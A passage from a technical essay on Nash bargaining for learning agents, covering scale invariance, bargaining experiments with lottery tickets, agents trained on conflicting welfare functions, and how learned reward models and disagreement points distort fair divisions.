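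A designer could prevent such shifts by scaling over a fixed list of conceivable outcomes instead of the available ones. This could also help the hospital, which would get the whole hour if the hour covered half the range between its worst and best conceivable outcomes and only a thousandth of the corresponding range for the photographs. But the result then depends on which outcomes are on the list, and the method still assumes that every agent's full range matters equally. *Fair Utilitarianism* remarks that economists have criticized 0-to-1 scaling almost as often as they have used it.

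### Where a common unit could come from

Defenders of the Nash product reply that the sum and the equal-gains rule need a common unit of utility, which agents' choices don't supply. For example, multiplying a learning agent's reward by 1,000 doesn't change its best policy. The hospital example avoided this problem by assuming that everyone already accepted the factor of 1,000.

*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* disputes the claim about choices. People don't notice very small changes, so their choices contain information that the standard economic model leaves out. We could use the smallest change a person notices as the unit and measure a gain by the number of noticeable steps it contains. This is somewhat plausible for people, but much less so for programs. A program that stores its returns to six decimal places can distinguish more steps than one that stores them to two,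 but that is no reason to give it more of the hour.

Money is a common unit of utility only if a dollar matters equally to everyone. The case for comparison is stronger when one organization owns all the agents and can decide how many sorted photographs would justify delaying surgery by a minute. That is a value judgement, but the organization has to make it anyway, and using the Nash product would only hide it. When the agents represent independent parties, no one has the same authority to decide how much one party's gain counts against another's loss.

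### Bargaining over lottery tickets

Economists have also tested scale invariance as a prediction about how people bargain. Roth and Malouf review a 1975 experiment in which Nydegger and Owen had pairs of students negotiate face to face. Ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth one cent to one player and two cents to the other. If utility is proportional to money, the Nash solution is 30 chips each. All ten pairs instead agreed to give 40 chips to the player who got one cent per chip and 20 to the other, so both received 40 cents.

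That experiment relied on an assumption about how the students valued money. In 1979 Roth and Malouf avoided this assumption by having players bargain over lottery tickets. A player with 40 percent of the tickets had a 40 percent chance of winning a personal cash prize and otherwise got nothing. As with the lottery for an indivisible hour, a player's expected utility is proportional to their share of the tickets, however cautious they are. Changing the prize changes only the unit of utility, so the Nash solution is an equal split of the tickets whatever the prizes are.

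The players sat at separate computer terminals, exchanged typed messages and met a different anonymous opponent in each of four games. Some players knew both prizes, and others knew only their own. The table shows player 1's average percentage of the tickets minus player 2's.

| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Limit on player 2's tickets | Both prizes known (11 pairs) | Only own prize known (8 pairs) | Gap that would equalize expected winnings |
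|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60 percent | 1.9 | −1.3 | 0 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | None | 34.6 | −2.5 | 50 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60 percent | 21.6 | 2.5 | 50 |

Players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost equally. When both prizes were known and unequal, the player with the smaller prize got more tickets. In the third game, the average gap corresponds to a ticket split of about 67 to 33 percent, roughly two thirds of the way from the Nash solution to equal expected winnings. Individual agreements varied widely around these averages.

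Equal splits by players who didn't know each other's prizes might mean that they respected scale invariance, or just that they liked dividing tickets equally. Roth and Malouf separated these explanations in a further experiment with 46 pairs, this time using chips with a cash value. In some games, player 1 had to give up two chips for each chip player 2 received, so player 1 could get up to 150 and player 2 up to 75. If an equal split is right when chips trade one for one, scale invariance requires 75 chips for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2, a gap of 37.5. Players who knew only the value of their own chips instead roughly equalized the number of chips, which both could see. They got close to 50 each, with average gaps between 2 and 7 chips.

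People rarely insisted on equality when it was wasteful. In one of Roth and Malouf's games, player 1 could get at most 60 percent of the tickets and player 2 at most 30. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on 60 and 30, and one chose 30 each. This supports the maximin rule over Kalai's strict equality.

### The effect of knowing the other's prize

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested whose knowledge produced the shift. One player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize. Depending on the game, both players knew both prizes, only the $20 player did, only the $5 player did, or neither did. In half the games the players also knew who had been told what, which made eight conditions. The $5 player would need 80 percent of the tickets for the two players to have equal expected winnings.

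The outcome depended most on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. Stanford lecture slides on these experiments, *Nash Bargaining*, report that agreements cluster around equal splits when neither player knows the other's prize. When both know, the player with the smaller prize wants more than half the tickets and often gets them. The knowledge could also make agreement less likely. When only the $5 player knew both prizes and the $20 player couldn't tell whether it did, 33 percent of negotiations failed, compared with 8 percent when neither player knew both prizes or could tell what the other knew.

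These results show that people compare gains when they can, but not that they care about equality for its own sake. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, proposed that information about prizes changes what each player expects the other to accept. In their experiment, one player could win $40 and the other $10. Many players unknowingly faced a computer for the first 15 of 25 games. Some learned to expect an equal split of the tickets, and others learned to expect an 80–20 split favouring the $10 player. They then played each other, and groups with different expectations reached different agreements, although the prizes and rules were the same.

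A defender of Nash can also question whether the lottery tickets measured utility, since they do so only if players care about nothing but their own winnings. A player who dislikes earning less than the other has different preferences after learning the other's prize, and scale invariance doesn't require the same agreement when preferences differ. This defence keeps the axiom but makes it harder to use, because a program would need utilities that include each agent's preferences about everyone else's share. The players also compared dollars, tickets and chips, not how much each of them needed the money.

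### Agents trained on different welfare functions

If designers disagree about how to compare utilities, their agents may fail to cooperate at all. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) made an early study of this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They trained agents separately, as two companies might, and then paired them. Their simplest test was a repeated game in which two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Maximising the sum of payoffs selects Bach, the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky, and the Nash solution is a fair coin toss between the two, worth 3 and 1.5 on average.

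*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, describes agents that each learned a cooperative policy, which maximized a chosen welfare function, and a punishment policy for use when the other player seemed to be cheating. One welfare function was the sum of the players' returns, and the other subtracted a penalty for inequality. Over 40 training runs, separately trained agents that both used the sum averaged payoffs of 3.87 and 0.97, and those that both used the inequality penalty averaged 2.00 each. When one used the sum and the other used the penalty, both averaged 0.00 because they kept going to different concerts.

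The other new test was a grid game with two kinds of coin. The players can collect one kind only by stepping on it together, which gives the highest total but benefits one player more. The player who benefits less can collect the other kind alone, if its partner tolerates this. Stastny and colleagues scored the results from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for the best result under either welfare function. When the first player used the sum, the score was 0.82 with a partner that also used the sum and 0.12 with one that used the inequality penalty. In this game, an agent could mistake its partner's attempt at fairness for cheating and punish it. By contrast, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in an ordinary coin game, which have only one obvious way to cooperate.

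Stastny and colleagues then built norm-adaptive agents, which can follow more than one welfare function. Such an agent first checks whether its partner is following another welfare function on the agent's own list. If so, the agent picks a function from the list again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the listed functions. In the coin game, replacing the partner that used the inequality penalty with a norm-adaptive one raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69. In the concert game, cooperation failed only when the two agents' lists had no function in common.

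Flexibility can lower an agent's payoff, as the working draft shows with a version of the concert game where agents announce their lists of welfare functions before playing. If both players list both functions, they choose one at random, and player 1 averages 3 while player 2 averages 1.5. If player 1 lists only the sum and player 2 lists both, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If player 2 lists only the inequality penalty and player 1 lists both, each gets 2. Each player therefore does better by listing only its preferred function when the other lists both, but if both do this, they get nothing.

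The dispute in the concert game also depends on the units of the payoffs. If we double player 2's payoffs, Bach gives 4 and 2 and Stravinsky gives 2 and 4. The game is now symmetric, so a fair coin toss satisfies the sum, the egalitarian rule and the Nash solution. An agent that ignores units would also toss a fair coin in the original game. Designers who compare utilities, however, must agree on the units as well as the rule. If two designers both choose the sum but one records player 2's payoffs at three times their original size, that designer's totals are 7 for Bach and 8 for Stravinsky. The other designer's totals are 5 and 4, so their agents would go to different concerts.

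## What learning from choices fixes about a utility function

The four views disagree about which features of a utility function should affect a division. When utilities are learned, the training data may not even determine those features. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions fit unlimited data of each common kind. They count the remaining ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits leads to the same result in use.

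Training a single agent usually passes this test, because the reward only has to make the right actions optimal. The Nash solution also requires each agent's utility to have the right shape and a zero that matches the disagreement utility. The table shows what each kind of data determines about an agent's return.

| What someone observes | Unit | Zero | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's best policy | Open | Open | Open |
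| A policy with random variation of a known form and size | Fixed by the size of the variation | Open | Fixed by the assumed form |
| A ranking of all policies, including random ones | Open | Open | Fixed by choices under risk |
| Error-free comparisons of single sure outcomes | Open | Open | Open |
| Comparisons with Bradley–Terry errors | Fixed by the error rate | Open | Fixed by the assumed form |
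| Error-free comparisons of lotteries | Open | Open | Fixed by choices under risk |
| Exact numerical returns | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

### Watching what an agent does

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. The simplest version assumes that the behaviour is optimal, but many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) review in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Even if the agent clearly has one best action in each state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others fits as well as the true reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell addressed this problem in 2000, in one of the earliest papers on the method. Their algorithm picks the fitting reward that best separates the observed policy from the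 alternatives. This is a sensible way to choose, but it provides no further evidence about the agent.

Suppose we see only that agent 2 always takes the whole hour when it has the computer to itself. Its utility could be y, √y or the tenth root of y, where y is its share of the hour. If agent 1 has linear utility, the Nash solution would give agent 2 a half, a third or an eleventh of the hour, respectively.

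Behaviour that varies is more informative, provided we know the form of the variation. In entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, an agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable, and a number λ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy then takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. Cao and colleagues prove that if λ is known, the rewards that could have produced a policy π are exactly those of the form

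f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the states that may follow)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, and v can assign any number to each state. With n states and k actions, a reward function has nk values, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves the n values of v undetermined.

Suppose λ is 1 and a robot in a corridor takes the left door 73 percent of the time and the right door 27 percent. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so going left is worth about 1 more to the robot than going right. But we can't tell from these choices whether the robot likes the left door itself or the room behind it.

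This ambiguity matters less for bargaining than it might seem. When we add up discounted rewards from a given starting state, the v terms cancel from one step to the next, leaving only the starting state's own v. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same constant, so only the zero point of the utility scale remains undetermined.

That holds only while the environment stays the same. If an agreement changes which room is behind which door, the two explanations of the robot's behaviour imply different utilities for the agreement. This matters with several learning agents, because each agent's environment includes the others, and the purpose of an agreement is to change what they do. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the next state, data of this kind put no limit on the expected reward, in the new environment, of any action whose consequences have changed.

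Cao and colleagues propose observing behaviour under the same reward function with two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, which can determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on this idea. The environments must be "value-distinguishing", which roughly means that the ambiguity about the reward left by one is not also left by the other.

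### Asking an agent to compare or rate

Alamdari and colleagues note that replacing a reward R with aR + b, where a is positive, preserves an agent's ranking of all policies, including random ones. Conversely, if two rewards produce the same ranking, their returns differ only by such a change, unless the agent is indifferent between all policies. Random mixtures of the agent's best and worst policies measure the value of any other policy, just as chances of the whole hour measured the value of half an hour. Nobody could collect the whole ranking, since there are infinitely many policies, but comparisons of lotteries over possible histories give the same kind of information. Skalse and colleagues show that these comparisons determine the return up to its unit and zero, which is what the Nash product requires.

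Comparisons of single sure outcomes reveal only their order. Comparisons of sequences can reveal more, because a return adds up rewards over time. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount the future is indifferent between an hour of computing time today with none tomorrow and half an hour on each day. If getting no time has a reward of 0, the reward for half an hour must be half the reward for an hour. Skalse and colleagues find that in some environments, error-free comparisons of sequences determine everything about the reward except its unit. In others, the comparisons fit any increasing transformation of the reward that keeps zero at zero. Even where they determine the reward function's shape, that shape describes trade-offs over time rather than attitudes to risk. Someone who is indifferent about how to spread their computing time across two days may still dislike gambling with it.

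Exact numerical returns determine the whole utility function, including its zero, but a person's ratings are not returns. If agent 2 gives one star to no computing time, four stars to half an hour and five to the whole hour, then half an hour is three quarters of the way up the scale. Agent 2 may not have meant that it would demand a 75 percent chance of the whole hour in exchange for a certain half hour. We also can't tell from the stars whether one star is what agent 2 would get without an agreement.

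### The Bradley–Terry model, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually fits a reward model to comparisons that contain errors. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Rearranging gives the score difference as the logarithm of the odds:

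s(A) − s(B) = log(P/(1 − P))

If people choose A over B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the utility gap between A and B is log 3, or about 1.1. Enough comparisons determine the gap between every pair of options.

Choices do not determine the zero of the utility function, because adding a constant to every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged. Skalse and colleagues also consider comparisons with an empty sequence worth exactly zero, which would fix the zero, but ordinary comparisons of two outputs do not. The unit depends on how noisy the choices are. Suppose an agent has utility u and its choices follow the model with scores s = βu, where a larger β means more consistent choices. The data determine only the product βu, so an agent with the same utility but half the consistency gets scores half as large. Halving an agent's scores does not change which outcome maximizes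 the Nash product, but it would halve that agent's weight in a sum of scores.

The shape comes from assuming that an agent errs equally often on two pairs of outcomes whenever their utility gaps are equal. Skalse and colleagues stress that choices carry information about the size of the gaps because the errors are logistic, and that many other kinds of error would not provide this information. An agent that makes mistakes therefore reveals more about its utility than one that never does. If an agent never errs, widening every gap always improves the fit, so no set of scores fits best. The shape then depends on how the engineers limit the scores or when they stop training.

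Gupta and colleagues named this kind of fitting as a source of non-affine distortion. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the distortion can arise even with perfect estimates, because an agent's errors may depend on more than the utility gap. For example, an agent may easily tell five minutes from nothing but often confuse fifty minutes with fifty-five, even though it values the extra five minutes equally in both cases.

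### Agent 2 loses a third of its share

Suppose both agents value their shares of the hour linearly, so each would trade a certain half hour for a 50 percent chance of the whole hour. The Nash solution is an equal split. A designer doesn't know agent 2's utility, though, and learns it from comparisons of sure shares. Agent 2 finds large amounts harder to tell apart, and chooses a share y over a share z with probability

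(1 + 9y)/((1 + 9y) + (1 + 9z))

It picks half an hour over nothing 85 percent of the time, but the whole hour over half an hour only 65 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices perfectly with the score s(y) = ln(1 + 9y), which is 0 when agent 2 gets nothing. If the designer uses this score as agent 2's utility, the Nash product becomes

(1 − y) × ln(1 + 9y)

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

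(1 + 9y) × ln(1 + 9y) = 9(1 − y)

The solution is y ≈ 0.348, so agent 2's share falls from 50 percent to about 35 percent. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give agent 2 about 37 percent. More data wouldn't help, because the fitted score already reproduces every choice probability exactly.

Asking agent 2 about a single gamble would reveal the mistake. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for half an hour is ln 5.5/ln 10, or 0.74. If that score were a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, agent 2 would demand a 74 percent chance of the whole hour in exchange for a certain half, but it would actually accept 50 percent. The error can also give an agent too much time. An agent with square-root utility whose mistakes produce a linear score would get half the hour, although its attitude to risk would give it only a third.

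Agent 2 isn't cautious, so someone who thinks that caution should affect the division has no reason to accept the 35 percent. The score records how easily agent 2 tells amounts apart, so it fits better with the proposal to measure utility in just-noticeable steps. But that proposal was meant to supply a common unit for adding utilities, which is a different rule from the Nash product.

Replacing the logistic curve with another standard one makes much less difference. If the designer assumes normally distributed errors instead, the score for half an hour is between 0.72 and 0.76 of the way up the scale, depending on which comparisons the designer uses. The distortion comes mainly from assuming that equal utility gaps produce equal error rates.

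### Clipping and squashing rewards

Training can also change the shape of a utility that was initially correct. Engineers often limit the size of rewards because a few very large ones can make learning unstable. Clipping replaces every reward above a limit with the limit. Squashing passes rewards through a curve that flattens out, such as a logarithm.

If the training process clips agent 2's utility at 0.4, the clipped utility stops rising once agent 2 has 0.4 of the hour. If agent 1's utility is linear, the Nash solution then gives agent 2 0.4 of the hour instead of 0.5. Clipping at 0.6 would leave the equal split unchanged, because that limit is above the 0.5 that agent 2 gets without clipping.

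Squashing can make the unit matter again. Suppose the program records agent 2's utility as log(1 + y), where y is its share in hours. Agent 2 then gets about 45 percent of the hour. Measuring the share in minutes instead makes the squashed utility log(1 + 60y), and agent 2 gets about 25 percent. Rescaling a utility still doesn't change the Nash bargaining outcome, but here the unit changes before the logarithm is applied, so the utility function changes shape.

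In reinforcement learning, programs usually clip or squash each reward before adding them up, which can change the ranking of outcomes. If rewards are clipped at 1, a single reward of 10 counts for less than two rewards of 1. Rewards of 4 and 0 have a higher total than rewards of 1 and 2, but after taking square roots, the totals are 2 and about 2.41. An ordinal rule doesn't fix this, because the ranking it uses is already wrong.

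### How an error reaches the division

Small errors in a learned utility usually have small effects. At the Nash solution, each agent's marginal utility divided by its surplus is the same (this ratio is the inverse of the agent's fear of ruin). For two agents with linear utility, the condition is 1/x = 1/(1 − x), where x is agent 1's share. Now suppose the learned utility makes agent 1's ratio 10 percent too high:

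1.1/x = 1/(1 − x)

x = 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.524

The error raises agent 1's share from 50 percent to about 52.4 percent, just as a 10 percent increase in agent 1's bargaining weight would. The error is much larger in the example with the logarithmic score. At an equal split, the score's ratio for agent 2 is 0.96 instead of 2, which is 52 percent too low.

An error in an agent's surplus changes the ratio more when the surplus is close to zero, because the surplus is the denominator. An error of 0.02 in a surplus of 0.5 changes the ratio by about 4 percent. The same error in a surplus of 0.05 changes it by 67 percent if the estimate is too low and 29 percent if it is too high. If a surplus of 0.05 is equally likely to be recorded as 0.03 or 0.07, these errors don't cancel, and the average ratio is 19 percent too high. For a surplus of 0.5, errors of the same size make the average less than 0.2 percent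 too high. A learning procedure that keeps re-estimating the surplus will therefore tend to give too much weight to whichever agent is gaining least. An error larger than the surplus can make the recorded surplus negative, and then the logarithm that most programs maximize is undefined.

### Nash welfare with many people's feedback

*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) combines Bradley–Terry reward models with the Nash product. The system learns one policy for several parties who disagree, using comparisons each party has already made. It fits a separate reward to each party's comparisons instead of pooling them, because pooling can hide a compromise.

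In their example, half the users rank the options A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A. Every pair of options ties in the pooled data, so a single reward model gives all three the same reward. With separate rewards, each group's favourite is worth 1, its least favourite 0, and C is worth 1 − ε to both.

The example also shows how much the method relies on the shape of the rewards. If ε is 0.1, C gives both groups 0.9, and tossing a coin between A and B would give them only 0.5. If ε is 0.9, C gives them 0.1, and both would prefer the coin toss. Each group ranks the three options the same way in both cases, but under the Bradley–Terry model it chooses C over its least favourite 71 percent of the time in the first case and 52 percent in the second. If those percentages reflect something other than strength of preference, the system may choose the wrong compromise.

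The 2024 version removes the arbitrary zero point by subtraction. For each prompt, a party's surplus is its reward for the chosen response minus its reward for the response it likes least, so any constant added to all its rewards cancels out. However, the least-liked response may not be what the party would get without agreement.

In a later version of the paper, Zhong and colleagues drop the subtraction. They add a constant C₀ to every reward, large enough to keep all rewards positive, and maximize the geometric mean of the parties' expected rewards. They acknowledge that the constant cancels out of every comparison, that different values may lead to different policies, and that their guarantees hold only for the value chosen.

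The effect can be large. Suppose two parties divide the computing hour and x is party 1's share. Party 1's score is 2x − 1 and party 2's is 0.8(1 − 2x). Party 2's scores may be smaller only because its choices are less consistent. All scores lie between −1 and 1, so C₀ can be any number above 1, and the system maximizes

(C₀ + 2x − 1) × (C₀ + 0.8(1 − 2x))

| How the system sets the zero | Party 1's share |
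|---|---|
| Subtracts each party's lowest score | 0.50 |
| Adds C₀ = 1.1 | 0.57 |
| Adds C₀ = 2 | 0.63 |
| Adds C₀ = 4 | 0.75 |
| Adds C₀ = 8 | 1.00 |

When C₀ is much larger than a score s, log(C₀ + s) is close to log C₀ + s/C₀. Maximizing the product is then nearly the same as maximizing the sum of the scores. That sum depends on the scores' units, which here come from how consistently each party chooses. With C₀ = 8, party 2 loses the whole hour because it makes slightly more mistakes. The constant keeps every party's value away from zero, where estimation errors do the most harm, but it also removes the invariance to units that is the main argument for using the Nash product with scores of this kind.

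Zhong and colleagues also bound the error from having limited data. They assume that each reward is a weighted sum of d known features (for instance, a language model's internal representation of a response) and that the parties' weights all lie in a shared space with only r dimensions. With M parties and n comparisons from each, the error in every party's fitted reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most proportional to

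√((r² + d·r²·log d/M + log(M/δ))/n)

The middle term shrinks as parties are added, because everyone's comparisons help find the shared space. Halving the error requires four times as many comparisons from each party. The bound on the loss of Nash welfare has the same form, multiplied by a number that measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy's responses.

In a simulation with 24 parties, three prompts and nine possible responses, the method came closer to the best achievable Nash welfare than fitting each party separately or pooling everyone's comparisons. Separate fitting improved with more data, but the pooled models remained substantially below that optimum. The simulated parties' rewards had the form the method assumes, so the result is evidence only about sampling error. If people's mistakes don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, collecting more comparisons won't remove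 the resulting distortion.

These assumptions justify treating the learned scores as correct up to an affine change, but only as descriptions of what determines each party's error rates. To use them as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, a designer must also assume that the same numbers determine the party's choices between gambles, and comparisons of sure responses can't test that assumption. Zhong and colleagues do consider one failure of the model, in which parties' preferences may be cyclic. For that case, they drop scores and Nash welfare and look for a random choice that no alternative beats on average.

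### A separate teacher for each agent

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, claim more from weaker assumptions. In their method, MAGPIE, each agent in a team has its own teacher, which compares two short stretches of behaviour and picks the one that is better for that agent's role. A Bradley–Terry model turns each teacher's answers into a reward, and the team trains on the sum. ("Nash" in the paper refers to a Nash equilibrium, not to the Nash solution.)

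Mu and colleagues state a theorem that, with enough comparisons, each learned reward converges to the teacher's true reward up to an affine transformation. They assume only that a teacher prefers whichever stretch has the higher total reward, so the choices depend only on the order of the totals. If each stretch lasted a single step, for example, a true reward r and its cube would produce exactly the same answers. Their proof also takes the teacher's choice probabilities to follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, which the assumption doesn't imply. If they did follow it, the probabilities would fix the reward's unit as well, leaving only an additive constant undetermined. Longer stretches might still determine the reward's shape in some environments, as Skalse and colleagues found for sequences, but Mu and colleagues don't show that their environments are among them.

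A later theorem in the paper uses the same two constants, α and β, to relate every agent's learned reward to its true reward. The method adds the rewards, so without a common α, an agent with a larger α would count for more. Using a different α for each agent would not change which outcome maximizes a Nash product, but an error in the shape of a learned reward could.

The experiments can't supply the missing assumption either, because the teachers are scripts that calculate a score for each stretch and report which is higher. Mu and colleagues describe no random errors in these answers, so there are no error rates to measure gaps from. The training also penalizes a reward model when a stretch its teacher prefers has a lower estimated total for the whole team. An agent's learned reward may therefore include some of its teammates' interests, which is useful in a team but would misstate the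 agent's own gains in a negotiation.

MAGPIE performed about as well as a standard method trained on the true task reward, both in three small simulated games and on a simulated phone production line. This is good evidence that the learned rewards can train a team with a common goal. It is weak evidence that they can divide gains between agents with different goals, because two rewards that train the same behaviour can give different splits. With scripted teachers, a designer could skip the comparisons and use the scripts' scores directly, although someone would still have to decide whether those scores represent attitudes to risk. Human teachers have no such scores, so the designer would need to ask them about gambles.

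## How the disagreement point is set, and what an error in it costs

Choice data usually don't determine the zero of a utility function, so a system that maximizes a Nash product must get it from somewhere else. Changing a utility's unit doesn't affect which outcome maximizes a product of raw returns, but changing its zero can. Xu and colleagues call Nash welfare scale-invariant and recommend it partly for that reason. Alamdari and colleagues fault methods that maximize Nash welfare because affine transformations of the rewards can change their results. Both claims are correct, because an affine transformation can change the zero as well as the unit.

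For example, suppose both agents have a disagreement utility of zero, and one policy gives them returns of 2 and 8 while another gives them 4 and 5. The products are 16 and 20, so the second policy wins. Adding 10 to agent 1's returns changes the products to 96 and 70, so the first policy wins. If the program also adds 10 to agent 1's disagreement utility, the products stay at 16 and 20. The objection therefore applies to products that keep the baseline at zero when returns shift, but not to the product Nash defined.

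In Alamdari and colleagues' experiments, a zero baseline would have made the Nash product useless. Each agent's rewards depend on warehouses and are always zero or negative, because monitoring a warehouse subtracts 1 and an incident subtracts much more. When all ten agents have negative returns, the product is positive and grows as everyone's losses grow. Alamdari and colleagues avoid this by rescaling each agent's return so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1, and calculating Nash welfare from the rescaled returns. This amounts to using the return from each agent's worst policy as its disagreement utility.

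Adding a constant to every reward doesn't always add a constant to the return. *Scale invariance versus translation variance in Nash bargaining problem* (2011) argues that bargaining theory should forbid shifts of utility, but it does so by adding the constant to the value of each item traded. Suppose a trader gives up three books worth 2 each for a bicycle worth 8, and so gains 2. Adding 5 to the value of every item turns this into a loss of 8, because the three books are now worth 21 and the bicycle 13. Adding 5 to the trader's total utility before and after the trade leaves the gain at 2. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a bonus of 1 per time step adds 10 to every return if all episodes last ten steps. But if some agreements end an episode sooner, the bonus favours the slower ones, and correcting the disagreement utility can't undo that.

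### Half of an error reaches the split

In the computing-hour example with linear utilities, let the disagreement utilities be d₁ and d₂, which add up to less than 1. The Nash solution maximizes

(x − d₁) × (1 − x − d₂)

Setting the derivative to zero makes the two surpluses equal, so

x = (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2

Each agent gets its disagreement utility plus half of what is left. If the program records d₁ as 0.1 too high, agent 1 gets an extra 0.05 of the hour. The split depends only on d₁ − d₂, so equal errors in the two cancel out and errors in opposite directions add up.

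How much an error in the disagreement point changes the split depends on the bargaining problem. When five agents with linear utility divide the hour, overstating one agent's disagreement utility by 0.1 gives that agent an extra 0.08 of the hour and each of the others 0.02 less. When the hour is divided between two agents, and agent 2 has square-root utility and gets nothing without agreement, agent 1's share is (2 + d₁)/3, so it changes by only a third of any error in d₁.

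An error that is small in hours can be large compared with the gains from agreeing. Suppose each agent has a slower machine of its own that is worth 0.4 of an hour. By agreeing, they gain only 0.2 in total, or 0.1 each, so an error of 0.1 in d₁ moves half of one agent's gain to the other. An error larger than the total gain, in either direction, prevents a deal. If the program records d₁ as 0.1 instead of 0.4, it offers agent 1 a share of 0.35, and agent 1 does better by refusing. If it records 0.7, the two disagreement utilities add up to 1.1, and the program finds no agreement that benefits both agents, although many exist.

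### A constant added to every utility

When a program adds a large constant to every utility to keep them all positive, as Zhong and colleagues' later method does, maximizing Nash welfare becomes nearly the same as maximizing the sum of the utilities, so the outcome again depends on the units of each agent's utility. The table shows this effect in the computing-hour example, listing agent 1's share of the hour when u₂ = 1 − x and both agents get 0 without agreement.

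| Constant added to both utilities | Agent 1's share if u₁ = x | Agent 1's share if u₁ = 4x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 100% |

These numbers follow from the half-size rule. Adding 1 to both utilities has the same effect as recording both disagreement utilities as −1. When u₁ = 4x, one unit of utility is worth a quarter of an hour to agent 1 and an hour to agent 2. In hours, the disagreement utilities are therefore −0.25 and −1, which gives agent 1 a share of (1 − 0.25 + 1)/2, or 0.875. The program divides the hour as if agent 2 would lose four times as much as agent 1 in a breakdown, although both would get nothing.

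### Baselines in use

The simplest baseline is zero, with rewards that can't be negative. This setup is common in work on bandits, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. In Xu and colleagues' ride-hailing example, a driver who gets no district earns nothing, so zero is an outcome that can occur. Zero is the right disagreement utility for a driver with no other work, but not for one who could switch to a rival app.

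Zero is harder to interpret as a disagreement utility in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (Wang and Xu, 2026). Each option yields several kinds of reward, all between 0 and 1, and each agent weights them differently. The objective is the product of the agents' expected utilities under one shared set of probabilities for choosing options. But each agent picks its own option and collects its own reward, so an agent that ignored the others could always choose its favourite and do at least as well as under any shared plan. The agents therefore have nothing to bargain over, and the product makes more sense as a standard of fairness than as a prediction of what they would agree to.

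Aldridge's baseline, each agent's average utility over all the objects, matches a random assignment only if every object has the same number of places. Suppose 100 pupils apply to two schools, one with 90 places and one with 10. Eighty pupils value only the small school, at 1, and the other twenty value only the large one, also at 1. A random assignment would give the first group 0.1 each and the second group 0.9, but Aldridge's formula sets every baseline at 0.5. The small school's 10 places can't give eighty pupils 0.5 each, so every allocation leaves some pupils below their baseline and, by Aldridge's definition, has a Nash welfare of zero. With the correct baselines, everyone could gain, because the twenty could all go to the large school and the eighty could each have a 12.5 percent chance of the small one.

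The worst-policy baseline may combine outcomes that can't happen together, because one agent's worst policy is often another agent's favourite. Those outcomes may also be much worse than refusing a deal. If agent 1 can fall back on a slower machine worth 0.4 of an hour and agent 2 on one worth 0.1, the Nash solution gives agent 1 a share of 0.65. If the baseline is instead each agent's worst division of the hour, both disagreement utilities are 0 and agent 1 gets only 0.5.

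Training the agents independently comes closest to what "no agreement" means. Each agent learns to increase only its own return, and the designer records what each one gets. A recent study reports results for such agents and for cooperative agents scored with an added constant.

### An offset that hides who loses

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents in three games where selfish behaviour hurts the group. Each agent learned to predict its own reward, then used the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards from what it saw happening to them. These estimates fed into a social preference. For example, a benevolent agent counts the others' gains partly as its own, while an inequity-averse agent loses reward when it is ahead of or behind the others. Mohamed and colleagues compared these agents with agents that saw everyone's true rewards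 and with independent learners that had no social preference.

None of the agents maximized Nash welfare. Mohamed and colleagues used it to choose training settings and to score the results. For N agents with average returns Rᵢ, their formula is

[(1 + R₁ + c) × (1 + R₂ + c) × … × (1 + Rₙ + c)]^(1/N) − 1

with Rᵢ + c replaced by zero if it is negative. The offset c is 5 in a game called Escape Room and 0 in the other two. Because of the extra 1, the formula in effect uses a disagreement utility of −6 in Escape Room and −1 elsewhere.

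In the main version of Escape Room, five agents have at most five steps to get out. An agent loses 1 each time it pulls the lever. If at least three agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and every agent waiting at the door earns 10. An agent that pulls the lever at every step loses 5, and the offset keeps even this worst possible return from being negative. But selfish agents learn not to pull the lever and earn 0, so 0 is the natural disagreement utility.

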